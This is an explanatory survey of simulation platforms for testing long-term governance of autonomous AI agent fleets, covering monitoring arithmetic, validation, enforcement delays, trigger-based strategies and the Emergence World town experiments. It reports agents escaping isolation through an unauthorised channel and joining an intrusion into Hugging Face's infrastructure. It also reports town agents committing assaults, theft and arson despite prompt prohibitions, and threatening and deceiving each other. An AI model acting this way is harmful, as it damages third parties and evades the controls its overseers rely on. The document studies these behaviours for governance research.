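# Simulation Platforms for Testing Long-Term Governance of Autonomous AI Systems

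## What a governance simulation is

A governance simulation is a computer model of AI systems operating under rules. Researchers use it to follow a governance strategy over months or years of simulated time, without waiting that long. A governance strategy is a set of rules, monitoring and sanctions for AI systems, with the conditions under which they change. The simulated systems are mostly agents, programs in which a large language model chooses one action after another, usually with tools and a memory, and often without a human approving each step.

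Suppose a company runs a thousand such agents to order supplies and pay invoices, and expects to run ten thousand soon. Some of them will break the rules. Should someone inspect the whole fleet once a year, or monitor it continuously with an automatic check that misses many violations? European law includes both approaches. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, cite the Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the AI Act still relies largely on reports from before a system reaches the market, and argues for continuing visibility into what deployed agents do.

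Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. If the yearly inspection catches every offender, an agent that goes wrong in a random month carries on for about six months. A monitor with a 10 per cent chance of catching an offender each month leaves it running for ten months on average. At 20 per cent the average is five months, and at roughly 17 per cent the two strategies leave offenders running equally long on average. But this calculation assumes that nothing reacts. The agents, or the people who configure them, may learn when the inspection is due, agents may copy one another's tricks, and the fleet grows while the inspection team may not. Once these effects influence each other, arithmetic is no longer enough, and somebody has to either try both strategies or simulate them.

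Testing governance rules in a ten-year real-world trial is not very practical. The agents of year ten will run on models that do not exist yet, so the results would mostly be about retired models. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) also argues that firms adapt to a rule, that its largest effects may come long after it is introduced, and that some paths are hard or impossible to reverse. Misconduct during the trial would be real, so few regulators would agree to run a control group. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company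 that hosts AI models and data.

### The loop

A simulation replaces the ten years with a loop. Each pass stands for a period, say a month, and has five steps.

1. **State of the world.** The program holds a record of how things stand: how many agents are at work, which of them break rules, what the inspectors know, how much of their budget remains.
2. **Actors' choices.** Each actor receives the part of that record open to it and picks an action. A purchasing agent pays a large invoice properly, or splits it in two to stay under an approval limit.
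3. **Rules applied.** Under yearly inspection nothing happens until month 12. Under continuous monitoring a random draw settles, every month, whether the monitor flags the split invoice. A flagged agent goes out of service.
4. **New state.** The program subtracts the lost money, removes the offenders, adds new agents and updates the memories of the rest.
5. **Measured outcome.** It logs the quantity of interest, such as money lost to misconduct, and starts again.

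After 120 passes, the simulation has covered ten simulated years, which is its horizon. A run is one execution of the program from start to finish, with one set of settings and one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws).

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop of this kind, built around benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete. In each of its 40 monthly rounds, six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product. An evaluator then scores their models and publishes a ranking, and the developers revise their beliefs about what the tests reward. Next, the program draws incidents at random, and a media actor reports on the month's events. Then 51 groups of consumers, a regulator and four kinds of funder respond, in that order, and their money and penalties reach the developers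 at the start of the next round. No actor can see a model's true capabilities, only its scores. Real regulators are in roughly the same position. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

When actors express their choices in ordinary language, a simulation needs a way to turn those words into consequences. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), an experiment on corruption among simulated government institutions, uses a component called the "Game Master", which reads each agent's written action, determines the result and updates the shared state. The experimenters barred it from introducing corrupt events of its own so that the results would reflect the agents' behavior rather than the Game Master's.

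### Comparing two strategies

One run shows one possible history, and a lucky one may flatter a bad strategy. So researchers run each strategy many times and compare averages. Write $Y(A, s)$ for the outcome of a run under strategy A with seed $s$. The quantity they want is the expected outcome under A minus the expected outcome under B, which they estimate from $n$ pairs of runs:

$$\Delta = E[Y(A)] - E[Y(B)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y(A, s_i) - Y(B, s_i)\right]$$

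Both runs in a pair use the same seed, so the two fleets can go through the same growth and the same bad months. Subtracting one result from the other then removes much of the variation due to chance. The variance of the estimate is $[\mathrm{Var}\,Y(A) + \mathrm{Var}\,Y(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y(A), Y(B))]/n$, so the more closely the paired results track each other, the fewer runs a researcher needs.

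*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms over 240 periods under five regulatory regimes, with 30 matched seeds for each. The firms learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can profitably operate. Under clear, machine-readable rules that never change, an index of consumer harm averaged 0.202 over the last 30 per cent of each run. The index fell to 0.177 under a regime that added some randomness to its audits and intervened when observed harm rose, with the same expected amount of auditing. Under a regime that only adjusted its rules from time to time, the index was 0.194, but the share of firms operating just inside the limit changed by only 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. The paper does not fit any of these numbers to a real market, so the size of the gaps between regimes means very little outside the model, though their ranking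 is worth attention.

Törnberg sees AI agents as an unusual opportunity to isolate the effect of a single rule. This is hard in human societies, where rules vary along with the people, resources and history, but researchers can put matched populations of AI agents under different rules while holding the models and tasks roughly constant. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) compares agents that can pass laws with agents that cannot, using eight language models in a game about a shared resource, with five runs per condition. Such small numbers of runs are common with language models. Dave and colleagues ran 50 seeds per condition when simple formulas made the developers' decisions and 10 when a language model did. They use the language-model runs mainly to inspect the reasoning and to check that the results agree in direction with those from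 the formulas.

### Kinds of tool

System dynamics describes the world as stocks, such as the number of agents in service and the number misbehaving, and flows, which are equations for how fast those numbers change. It handles delays and feedback well and runs almost instantly, but it does not represent individuals.

An agent-based model has many separate actors who follow their own decision rules, and the overall outcome arises from their interaction. He's market is an example of this kind of model. The "agents" need not involve AI, and most models in this tradition use only a few lines of arithmetic per actor.

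Microsimulation takes real or synthetic records of individual units, such as households or firms, and calculates how a rule would affect each one. It is usually used to estimate who would pay under a new tax. Its basic form does not model how the units influence one another, so it is less useful for studying misconduct that spreads between them.

Language-model agents choose their actions from a written description of the situation. The modeller does not have to write the decision rule in advance, and an agent may make a move that nobody listed. However, behaviour can change with the prompt, the persona, the memory and the choice of model, as *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) explains. Many platforms combine language models with other methods. For example, Dave and colleagues use language models for the developers, the regulator and the funders, and fixed formulas for the consumers.

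### Verification, calibration, validation, robustness

The fleet of purchasing agents can serve for all four terms.

Verification is checking that the program does what its designers specified. For example, a programmer can trace one agent through a simulated year to see whether a counting error has pushed the yearly inspection from month 12 to month 13.

Calibration is setting the model's parameters so that its output fits known data. If the company's logs record that 2 per cent of agents broke a spending rule last year, the modeller adjusts the temptation parameter until 2 per cent of the simulated agents break it too.

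Validation means checking that the model represents its real target well enough for a stated use. It requires data that the modeller did not use in calibration. For example, if a subsidiary switched to continuous monitoring two years ago, the modeller can check whether the model reproduces the change in violations there.

A conclusion is robust if it still holds after reasonable changes to how the modeller built the simulation. For example, the modeller could have the agents act before the monitor each month instead of after it, or double the speed at which agents copy each other. If the winning strategy changes, the modeller cannot yet conclude which strategy is best.

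The words "for a stated use" matter because a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, as Sargent (2015) explains in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*. Sargent says a model's builders should therefore specify the accuracy they need before they start or soon after. For example, a fleet model good enough to rank two strategies may be useless for deciding how many inspectors to hire. According to Sargent, the most important factor in checking a model is whether anyone can collect data on the real system. Nobody can yet collect such data for a decade of AI governance. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that no real ecosystem exists to test their own simulation against, so they offer its results as hypotheses.

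Passing one check does not help much with the others. In an early version of He's model, a more precise enforcement signal could make firms appear to crowd the legal limit even if their conduct had hardly changed. Checking the code for errors would not have exposed this, because the fault lay in the design, and He rebuilt the model to separate conduct from signal. *Model Capacity Frontier* observes that calibration is circular, since tuning the parameters presupposes that the model's structure is right, yet a modeller can judge the structure only under some setting of the parameters. Matching the 2 per cent figure does not show that the structure is right, because many quite different fleets would produce it.

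A simulation's results can also be only partly robust. Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and scoring weights the evaluator withholds. In the runs with language models, keeping a benchmark private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. When they changed the starting set of benchmarks and reran the version without language models, the gap never widened on two of those three, but it widened on the third with every set they tried. The general finding that privacy doesn't help on every benchmark is therefore more robust than any list of the benchmarks where it hurts.

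### Subjects and stand-ins

A language-model agent in a simulation may be the thing under study, or it may stand in for a human being or an institution. Nearly every dispute about these simulations depends on which role the agent has.

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues develop the simulation library Concordia at Google DeepMind. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), they call users who want a fair and repeatable test of AI systems "Evaluationists" and users who want a faithful model of some part of the real world "Simulationists". They argue that the same software can serve either group, but that a single scenario cannot serve both equally well.

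*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) belongs with the Evaluationists in that it studies shopping agents for their own sake, since such agents increasingly act in real markets. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and want scientists to study populations of AI agents in their own right, separately from any simulation of human society. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) instead covers agents used as proxies for people when real experiments would be expensive, slow or unethical.

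When AI agents are the subject of a simulation, they do not need to resemble humans. If purchasing agents collude in a way no human clerk would think of, that still counts as a finding. Researchers do need to check that the model, its instructions and its tools match those that companies deploy, and that the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside. It may behave differently if it has test awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is in an experiment or evaluation.

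Simulated agents that stand in for people need to be checked against human data. A simulated inspector that never tires, for example, can't show how human inspectors behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can resemble human groups in how much they cooperate without resembling individual people in how they decide. Such agents may be adequate for questions about totals, but not for predicting how people respond to a new sanction. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) also warns against treating a whole simulation as validated because each agent acts believably. It cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers used believability, as judged by humans or language models, as their main test.

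One simulation can use language models both as subjects and as stand-ins for people or organisations. In the fleet example, the purchasing agents are subjects, and a language model might also play the human inspectors. If a purchasing agent falsifies a record, that is evidence about how AI agents behave, but if an inspector does, it may only show that the model imitates inspectors badly. Dave and colleagues' simulation is about the AI industry, but every language model in it stands in for an organisation, so it offers no direct evidence on how AI agents behave under rules.

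### Five views of how to test a strategy

Some researchers want to run the AI agents themselves, as Emergence World does for weeks in an artificial town, because they doubt that any formula can predict what the agents will do. Others would model the society around the agents, because misconduct depends on who profits from it, who is harmed and who is watching. Advocates of robust decision making search many possible futures for a strategy that works tolerably in most of them, rather than look for one correct forecast. A fourth group includes human players, since officials and executives under pressure make choices that a modeller would not have put in a model. And some would rely on trials in real settings, because only there are the agents, the people and the consequences all real.

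## What a platform has to represent over long periods

Whichever of these views a researcher takes, a simulation has to represent the world in which the strategy operates. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of the field, names three component models, one each for the agents, their environment and the rules. A modeller can hold most of the environment and all of the rules constant over a simulated week, but very little stays constant over ten years. The longer simulation has to include whatever changes enough to affect the result.

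An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents, the fleet doubles every year, and inspectors can check 500 agents a year. After $t$ years, the share of the fleet that they can check in a year is

$$c(t) = \frac{500}{1000 \cdot 2^{t}}$$

Coverage is 50 per cent at the start, 25 per cent after one year, 12.5 per cent after two and about 3 per cent after four, when the company has 16,000 agents. At that rate, an agent is inspected on average once every 32 years.

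Suppose that breaking a spending rule earns the people who configure an agent $100 a year, and that an inspection always exposes the breach and costs them $400. Cheating pays when $100 > 400c$, that is, when coverage is below 25 per cent. In a first-year pilot, nobody would have a reason to cheat, so the company would conclude that 500 inspections are enough, and repeating the pilot that year would lead to the same wrong conclusion. From the second year on, coverage is below 25 per cent and everybody has a reason to cheat, although the agents, the inspectors and the rule are the same as before.

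### AI systems that grow and get replaced

The size of the fleet changes over time, and so do the models behind the agents. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulate the AI agents of three imaginary hospitals. They assume a 2 per cent chance each month that a vendor drops support for a given agent. At that rate, about 11 per cent of agents would lose support during their six-month runs, and about 91 per cent of the original fleet would lose it over ten years. A ten-year simulation that never replaced agents would therefore mostly describe agents that vendors no longer support.

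New models do not reliably follow rules better than old ones. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares how well different models comply with company rules. None complied fully, all of them broke rules when requests were urgent, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of their training predicted which models would comply best. A minimal but acceptable platform gives each agent a model version and a retirement date, then draws a new violation rate at replacement from the range that researchers have measured on existing models. This evidence does not support a violation rate that falls smoothly every year, though that would be simpler to program. Ability can follow an assumed growth curve, provided the researcher tries several curves.

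The software must also let agents arrive and leave. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform for simulating human societies over many steps, and its population generally stays fixed from the start of a study. A fixed population is reasonable for a panel of households but not for a fleet that doubles every year. A modeller also cannot always simulate 100 agents and multiply the results by 100. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking rule that works in a small group but breaks down in a large one, because agents learn to get ahead of the others by flooding the channel.

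### People and firms that adapt

Firms can respond to a rule by complying with it, breaking it, or arranging their business so that it no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without being illegal. They argue that a firm might try to stay outside the scope of the EU's AI Act, claim an exemption, or get its system into a more lenient category. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes firms that split a system into components so that no single component reaches the threshold for strict rules, which increases formal compliance without stopping the harm.

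A platform that simulates long periods has to model adaptation, because adaptation takes time. One simulation study of firms leaves the early part of each run out of its results because that part mostly reflects the firms' exploration and initial adjustment. A short test would measure little beyond this early phase.

The learning firms in He's model are also a good example of a simple version. Each firm chooses from a menu of seven strategies, ranging from exceeding the standard to openly violating it, and sometimes copies a profitable competitor. Each strategy has fixed values for cost, price and hidden harm. The weakness is that firms can only do what is on the menu. When He introduced partly random audits and a check on actual harm, the share of firms using edge strategies fell from 86.8 to 80.2 per cent, but the share choosing the loophole strategy rose from 11.4 to 12.6 per cent. The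 model could show that rise only because He had put the loophole on the menu.

Firms also differ in how easily they can comply with a rule or avoid it. Paz suggests starting with five types of actor: large integrated firms, start-ups, academic researchers, open-source communities and public bodies. That is probably enough detail for a first version.

### Institutions that act late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. As *Regulating AI Agents* notes, the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date is more than seven years after the proposal. Technical enforcement can be just as slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines tools for verifying an international treaty, such as meters built into chips to record how much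 computing the chips do. It estimates that these tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A simulation that makes them available from the start would therefore include years of protection that a strategy could not provide in reality.

Delays inside an organisation matter too. Prakash and colleagues propose a governance framework with a register of agents, automatic enforcement and automatic withdrawal of credentials. They assume that it is 50 per cent effective at first and 97 per cent effective in the sixth month. If it stalls at about 74 per cent instead, there are 0.186 incidents per agent per month rather than 0.111.

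A simple model of an institution needs only a queue and four numbers: the chance of detecting a breach, the number of cases officials can handle per month, the delay between breach and penalty, and the delay between proposing a rule and enforcing it. The modeller also has to decide who bears the penalty. If it comes three years after the breach, the company may have already retired the offending agent, so the penalty should normally fall on the company.

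### Resources, shocks and lasting changes

Inspectors, computing power and money are all limited, and a strategy tested without these limits will look better than it is. A first version only needs to give each actor a budget it cannot overspend.

A long simulation should include shocks because rare events become likely over time. Prakash and colleagues include a 0.5 per cent chance each month that the central control system partially fails, which cuts detection by 70 per cent while it lasts. The chance of at least one failure is 3 per cent over six months and 45 per cent over ten years. A short table of possible shocks with monthly probabilities is enough, and the researcher can schedule others by hand. Zhang and colleagues' platform supports scheduled events. In their model of Chicago households, two transit stations open in one district at the second step.

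Some shocks leave permanent damage. Paz, who earlier studied why students drop out of university, observes that a teachers' strike can make students drop out permanently where the curriculum is rigid. Some changes in AI governance are also hard or impossible to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and a company that dismisses its purchasing clerks may have nobody left who can do the work when it wants to switch off the AI agents that replaced them.

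The simplest way to represent an irreversible change is a switch that flips when some condition holds and never flips back. Researchers should record whether and when it flipped in each run, because averages across runs can mislead. If half the runs end in collapse and half end well, the average is a middling outcome that no run produced.

But a simulation can return to a point before the switch flipped. In Zhang and colleagues' platform, a researcher picks a step in a finished run and starts two branches from it, one with an intervention and one without. Both replay the recorded actions up to that step and compute new ones afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute any later difference to the intervention alone, which is right when decisions are computed from fixed formulas. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the branches may diverge even without an intervention,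 and each one needs several runs.

### Measures of success

One of He's regimes has a regulator that learns by trial and error. Consumer harm was lower under this regime than under ordinary rule updates, but the index of how much the rules changed was 3.111, compared with 0.244 for ordinary updates. Someone who looked only at harm would prefer the learning regulator and miss the cost to firms of complying with rules that keep changing.

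Five measures cover most needs: total harm over the run, harm in the worst month, the cost of enforcement, the number of rule changes, and the state of the world at the end. The last helps detect strategies that merely delay harm until after the run ends. The program should log both true harm and the harm that regulators can see.

### Seconds and years

An AI agent may act every few seconds, while a law may take years to change. A fixed fleet of 1,000 agents, each taking one action a minute, would take more than five billion actions in ten years. Calling a language model for each action would cost far too much, but a simulation that moves forward a year at a time would miss most of what the agents do.

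One solution is to split the simulation into a detailed part and a coarse part, each with its own clock. The detailed part simulates a sample of agents for a day under the current rules and measures how often they break those rules. The coarse part advances a month at a time. It multiplies that rate by the fleet size and the number of days, then updates budgets, pending cases and laws. The detailed part runs again only when something changes that could affect behaviour, such as a new rule, a new model or a large fall in coverage. Simulating ten years might then require a few dozen detailed days instead of 3,650.

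This works badly if misconduct spreads quickly. Agents that spread a trick to the whole fleet within an hour could do most of their damage between two monthly steps, and an average rate from a quiet day would not reveal it. The fast part therefore also has to estimate how likely and how large such cascades are, which takes more than one sampled day.

A simulator can also jump from event to event. It keeps a list of scheduled events, such as an inspection, a model's retirement or the start of a new law, and moves straight to the earliest one. This saves computation in quiet periods but saves little when thousands of agents are always busy.

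Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost in other ways. Their platform can use a language model for a small core of actors and simple rules for the rest, and a sampling weight lets one simulated person represent many. Researchers still have to choose the length of a step carefully, because by default an agent remembers only its last eight actions, one per step. If a step is a month, the agent will have forgotten what it did at one yearly inspection by the time the next one comes. Researchers can lengthen the memory if they notice the problem.

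### Strategies with triggers

A fixed setting such as "inspect 500 agents a year" suits the invented company's fleet at the start but is nearly useless four years later. A fixed 8,000 inspections a year would cover 50 per cent of the fleet in year four, but at the start it would mean checking every agent eight times a year. Comparing fixed settings over a long period therefore mostly shows which one suits the average year.

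A strategy for a changing world has to state what the regulator will do in response to what it observes. If $o_t$ is what the regulator observes at time $t$, $L$ is the delay before a decision takes effect and $a$ is the action, then

$$\text{fixed setting: } a_t = a \qquad\qquad \text{strategy with triggers: } a_{t+L} = \pi(o_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the written rule that turns observations into actions.

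Suppose the invented company decides to double its inspectors whenever coverage falls below 30 per cent, and that hiring and training take a year. Coverage reaches 30 per cent after about nine months. By the time the new inspectors start work, it has fallen to 15 per cent, and they only bring it back to 30. The rule then triggers again, and coverage keeps swinging between 30 and 15 per cent. Cheating is worthwhile when coverage is below 25 per cent, which is about nine months of every year. To keep coverage at 25 per cent or above, the company would have to start hiring when it is 50 per cent, on the first day. In general, the trigger level should be the lowest acceptable coverage multiplied by the factor by which the fleet grows during the delay.

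*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes triggers for tightening controls on the AI systems that developers use internally, modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital when credit grows quickly. The faster AI capabilities advance across the industry, the more testing, auditing and isolation each developer must provide. Mehta bases the normal requirements on recent trends, measured over weeks to a few quarters, because developers can game a single fixed threshold. A dangerous result in a capability test can tighten controls immediately. One proposed measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored relative to the highest level seen in the industry so far. An unchanged system's autonomy score would therefore fall as others became more autonomous, and a ten-year simulation could test whether that weakens the controls. Mehta has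 not yet tested the triggers and suggests doing so through exercises.

What a trigger responds to can matter more than how often it changes the rules. The most effective regime had two main parts: a response to a noisy, partly delayed measure of harm, and randomness in the audits. Rerunning the regime without the response raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, while rerunning it without the randomness raised the index only to 0.179.

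A good warning signal may also stop working as a fleet grows. Prakash and colleagues checked whether the share of agents without an active owner predicted the next month's incidents when there was no governance. In the medium-sized hospital system the correlation was 0.60, but in the large one it was about −0.47, perhaps because incidents had levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept rising. A trigger tuned on the medium fleet could mislead a few years later, when the fleet is larger. These results come from assumed numbers, but they are a reason to test triggers at several fleet sizes.

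### Proposed and working AI policy simulators

The closest published specification is the "policy simulation laboratory" in Paz's *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*. It is an agent-based model with four parts: populations of different actors, an environment of markets and technical limits, proposed regulations, and measures of both intended and unintended effects. A separate protocol adds monitoring, expiry dates for rules and automatic reviews, for example when compliance figures improve but harm does not fall. Nobody has built the laboratory, and Paz calls the wider framework an architectural template, not an implemented system. The framework's evidence comes from a model of student drop-out in engineering programmes at one Argentine university, and Paz acknowledges that comparable data on AI do not yet exist.

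Lee and colleagues specify a testbed for societies of AI agents. The agents should have their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and be numerous enough for group effects to appear. Researchers should be able to adjust each of these properties, for example by changing how often the platform audits its agents. They have so far found only partial versions of this testbed. Studies of collusion often simulate a market with just two agents, and a simulation with 10,000 agents used rules that its designers fixed in advance.

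*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower AI policy simulator and a collection of 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents. The simulator predicts whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The paper compares these predictions with the historical record, which is rare in this field. In predicting help or harm, a language model that considered all the actors at once scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Giving each actor its own agent lowered the score to 0.65, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised it only to 0.70. Adding interacting agents therefore does not always make a policy simulator more accurate. The simulator also produces longer chains of consequences, but the paper does not score them, so the results do not show whether it can follow a policy over several years.

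*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searches for good combinations of policies. It considers 31 possible measures for political manipulation alone, which make more than two billion combinations. A language model rewrites short stories set about five years ahead as if a given combination were in force, and a model aligned with ratings from members of the public estimates how much less harmful the new version seems. The search weighs this reduction in harm alongside cost and public support. The method can help narrow a long list of policies, but it doesn't simulate the years between the present and the story, when firms might look for loopholes and inspectors might fall behind.

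Prakash and colleagues' hospital model does simulate change over time, including growing AI fleets and gradual adoption of controls. In the simulation, their framework reduced incidents by 56 to 63 per cent compared with no governance. But they chose the detection rates themselves, 78 to 92 per cent for their framework and 25 to 50 per cent for a generic alternative, so the framework's advantage over the alternative is largely an assumption. The simulation stops at six months, partly because nobody can yet calibrate the longer-term assumptions. None of these working systems combines growing AI fleets, evasive firms and slow enforcement over several years.

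The table compares how the four types of tool handle each part.

| Part | System dynamics | Agent-based model | Microsimulation | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing and changing AI systems | Fleet totals and average ability | A version and retirement date for each agent | New records for each period | Real behaviour, but only of today's models |
| Adaptive people and firms | One average response | Learning and copying from a fixed menu | Absent from the basic form | Can find unlisted moves; sensitive to prompts |
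| Slow institutions | Strong on delays and backlogs | Individual cases in a queue | Effects of a rule, without the delay | Can debate and draft rules; costly to run |
| Resources and shocks | Stocks with sudden changes | Separate budgets and random events | Before-and-after comparison | Need a separate program to keep accounts |
| Irreversible changes | Thresholds for the whole system | One-way switches for each actor | Weak | Need a permanent record outside the agents' memory |
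| Measures of success | Totals over time | Totals and differences between actors | Who gains and who loses | Actions and stated reasons, which need scoring |

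## Running AI agents for weeks in an artificial town

The most direct way to learn how AI agents behave under rules is to give real agents rules and watch them. The agents are the subjects of the study, so they do not have to imitate humans. The modeller also does not have to guess a violation rate or list the loopholes in advance, as He had to for simulated firms.

People who favour this approach also think that most existing tests stop too early. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) points out that standard tests give one agent one task and score it within minutes or hours. Companies run agents for weeks, often beside agents built on other vendors' models. A one-hour test of a single agent would miss two effects of running agents this way. An agent that rereads its own notes every day may turn a small habit into a fixed one, which researchers call drift. Agents also react to one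 another, so a purchasing agent that sees its neighbours splitting invoices may start splitting its own.

### Smallville and Project Sid

In 2023, Park and colleagues at Stanford built Smallville, the first influential town of this kind. Each resident kept a stream of memories, which the program scored by importance, and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. Park's team wanted believable social behaviour and ran the town for one to seven simulated days. A year later, in Project Sid, the company Altera AI put much larger populations into the video game Minecraft. The agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion. The experiment lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game.

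According to Akkil and colleagues, both projects used models from a single vendor, and their residents had only informal norms. Neither could show what happens when agents from competing companies live together for weeks under laws they can change.

### How Emergence World works

The New York start-up Emergence AI released Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, in May 2026. The town's clock and weather follow New York City's, and its ten agents can read live news and search the internet. Each agent has a name and a role, such as Flora, the resource strategist, and Anchor, the conflict mediator.

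At every turn, the program writes a prompt describing the agent's surroundings, needs and relationships, and the agent responds by calling one of more than 120 tools. It can walk somewhere, send a message, publish a blog post, run code or vote. Three kinds of memory persist between turns: a time-stamped log of events, diaries in which the agent summarises its experience, and a record of its relationships with the other residents.

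Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also steal credits.

The residents govern themselves by voting on proposals, which any of them can make and which pass with 70 per cent approval. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, punish an agent, redistribute credits, add a tool, or create or delete a resident. A language model acting as town administrator carries out these decisions, but it sometimes fails. In one town it marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared, and the survivors spent days preparing a welcome.

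The program itself enforces some limits. For example, an agent cannot vote from the library, because the program checks its location before running the voting tool. An instruction in a prompt works only as long as the model follows it, so Akkil and colleagues recommend program-level limits for real deployments. But their town has no such limits on crime. Any agent can call the tools for punching, theft and arson, and only the prompt and the tool descriptions forbid it. Akkil and colleagues allowed this to see what the agents would choose. The crime figures therefore measure how well the models obey written prohibitions. They don't measure how much crime a program-level limit would prevent, which for these three tools is presumably all of it.

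### Five towns

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for 15 days, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
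| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes, most disagreement | 15 |

Emergence AI's web summary, *Emergence World*, gives the crime totals, which count successful punches, thefts and arsons. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back within the same minute. Theft and threats followed within 90 minutes, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The Claude agents spent their first day passing a dozen measures, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. The GPT-5-mini agents committed so few crimes that their town would rank second best on crime alone, but they did not take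 the actions they needed to survive.

Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators to avoid this mistake. Besides survival, crime, voting and constitutional growth, they measure how much of the town and its toolset the agents use, how much they write in public, what relationships they form, how credits circulate, whether they create new tools, and how often they deceive one another. Some indicators have several parts. For example, the diversity of relationships is

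$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of declared relationships that are of type $i$, such as rival or collaborator. The mixed town scored 0.81 on this measure, against 0.65 for the Claude town. It also had the most public writing, the widest use of tools and the busiest trade in credits, although seven of its ten residents died. An operator watching those four numbers would have thought that the town was flourishing.

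Approval rates can also mislead. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the Claude town's rate was 98 per cent. But a proposal there passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer in supporting it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. Opponents may often have had no chance to vote, so the high rate may partly reflect the voting procedure.

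### Misconduct changed with the company an agent kept

In the all-Grok town, 4.6 per cent of the agents' actions were violations. In the mixed town, the rate for Grok agents was 0.4 per cent, or 10 violations in 2,277 actions. The rate for Gemini agents was also somewhat lower in the mixed town, at 4.2 per cent instead of 5.3, and the rate for GPT-5-mini agents hardly changed. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions, all committed by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had twice burned Kade's home and the library. Kade later threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice.

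Akkil and colleagues call this pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. If they are right, a regulator certifying a model would have to test it among the agents it is likely to meet, as well as in isolation.

The fall in the Grok rate is large, but norms are only one possible explanation. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The all-Grok town also had a Grok conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended physical confrontations, and a Grok resource strategist, and both took part in its first outbreak of violence. Akkil and colleagues observe that violation rates varied more with the model than with the role. The risk researcher committed violations in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6 per cent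 in the all-Grok town. But within the mixed town, Flora's rate was 7.8 per cent and Anchor's was 0.6 per cent, although both ran on Gemini, so the role or the agent's own history evidently matters a good deal too. A fairer test would compare the same three Grok roles in both towns.

Less retaliation could also explain much of the fall. Violence in the all-Grok town came in chains of retaliation. Grok agents whose neighbours seldom hit back would have had fewer attacks to retaliate against, even if they had learned no new norm. Which explanation is right matters for governance, because separating two quarrelling agents would stop a chain of retaliation but do little about a norm that had already spread through the town.

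The mixed town's crime total rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the company's web summary, is that the total levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

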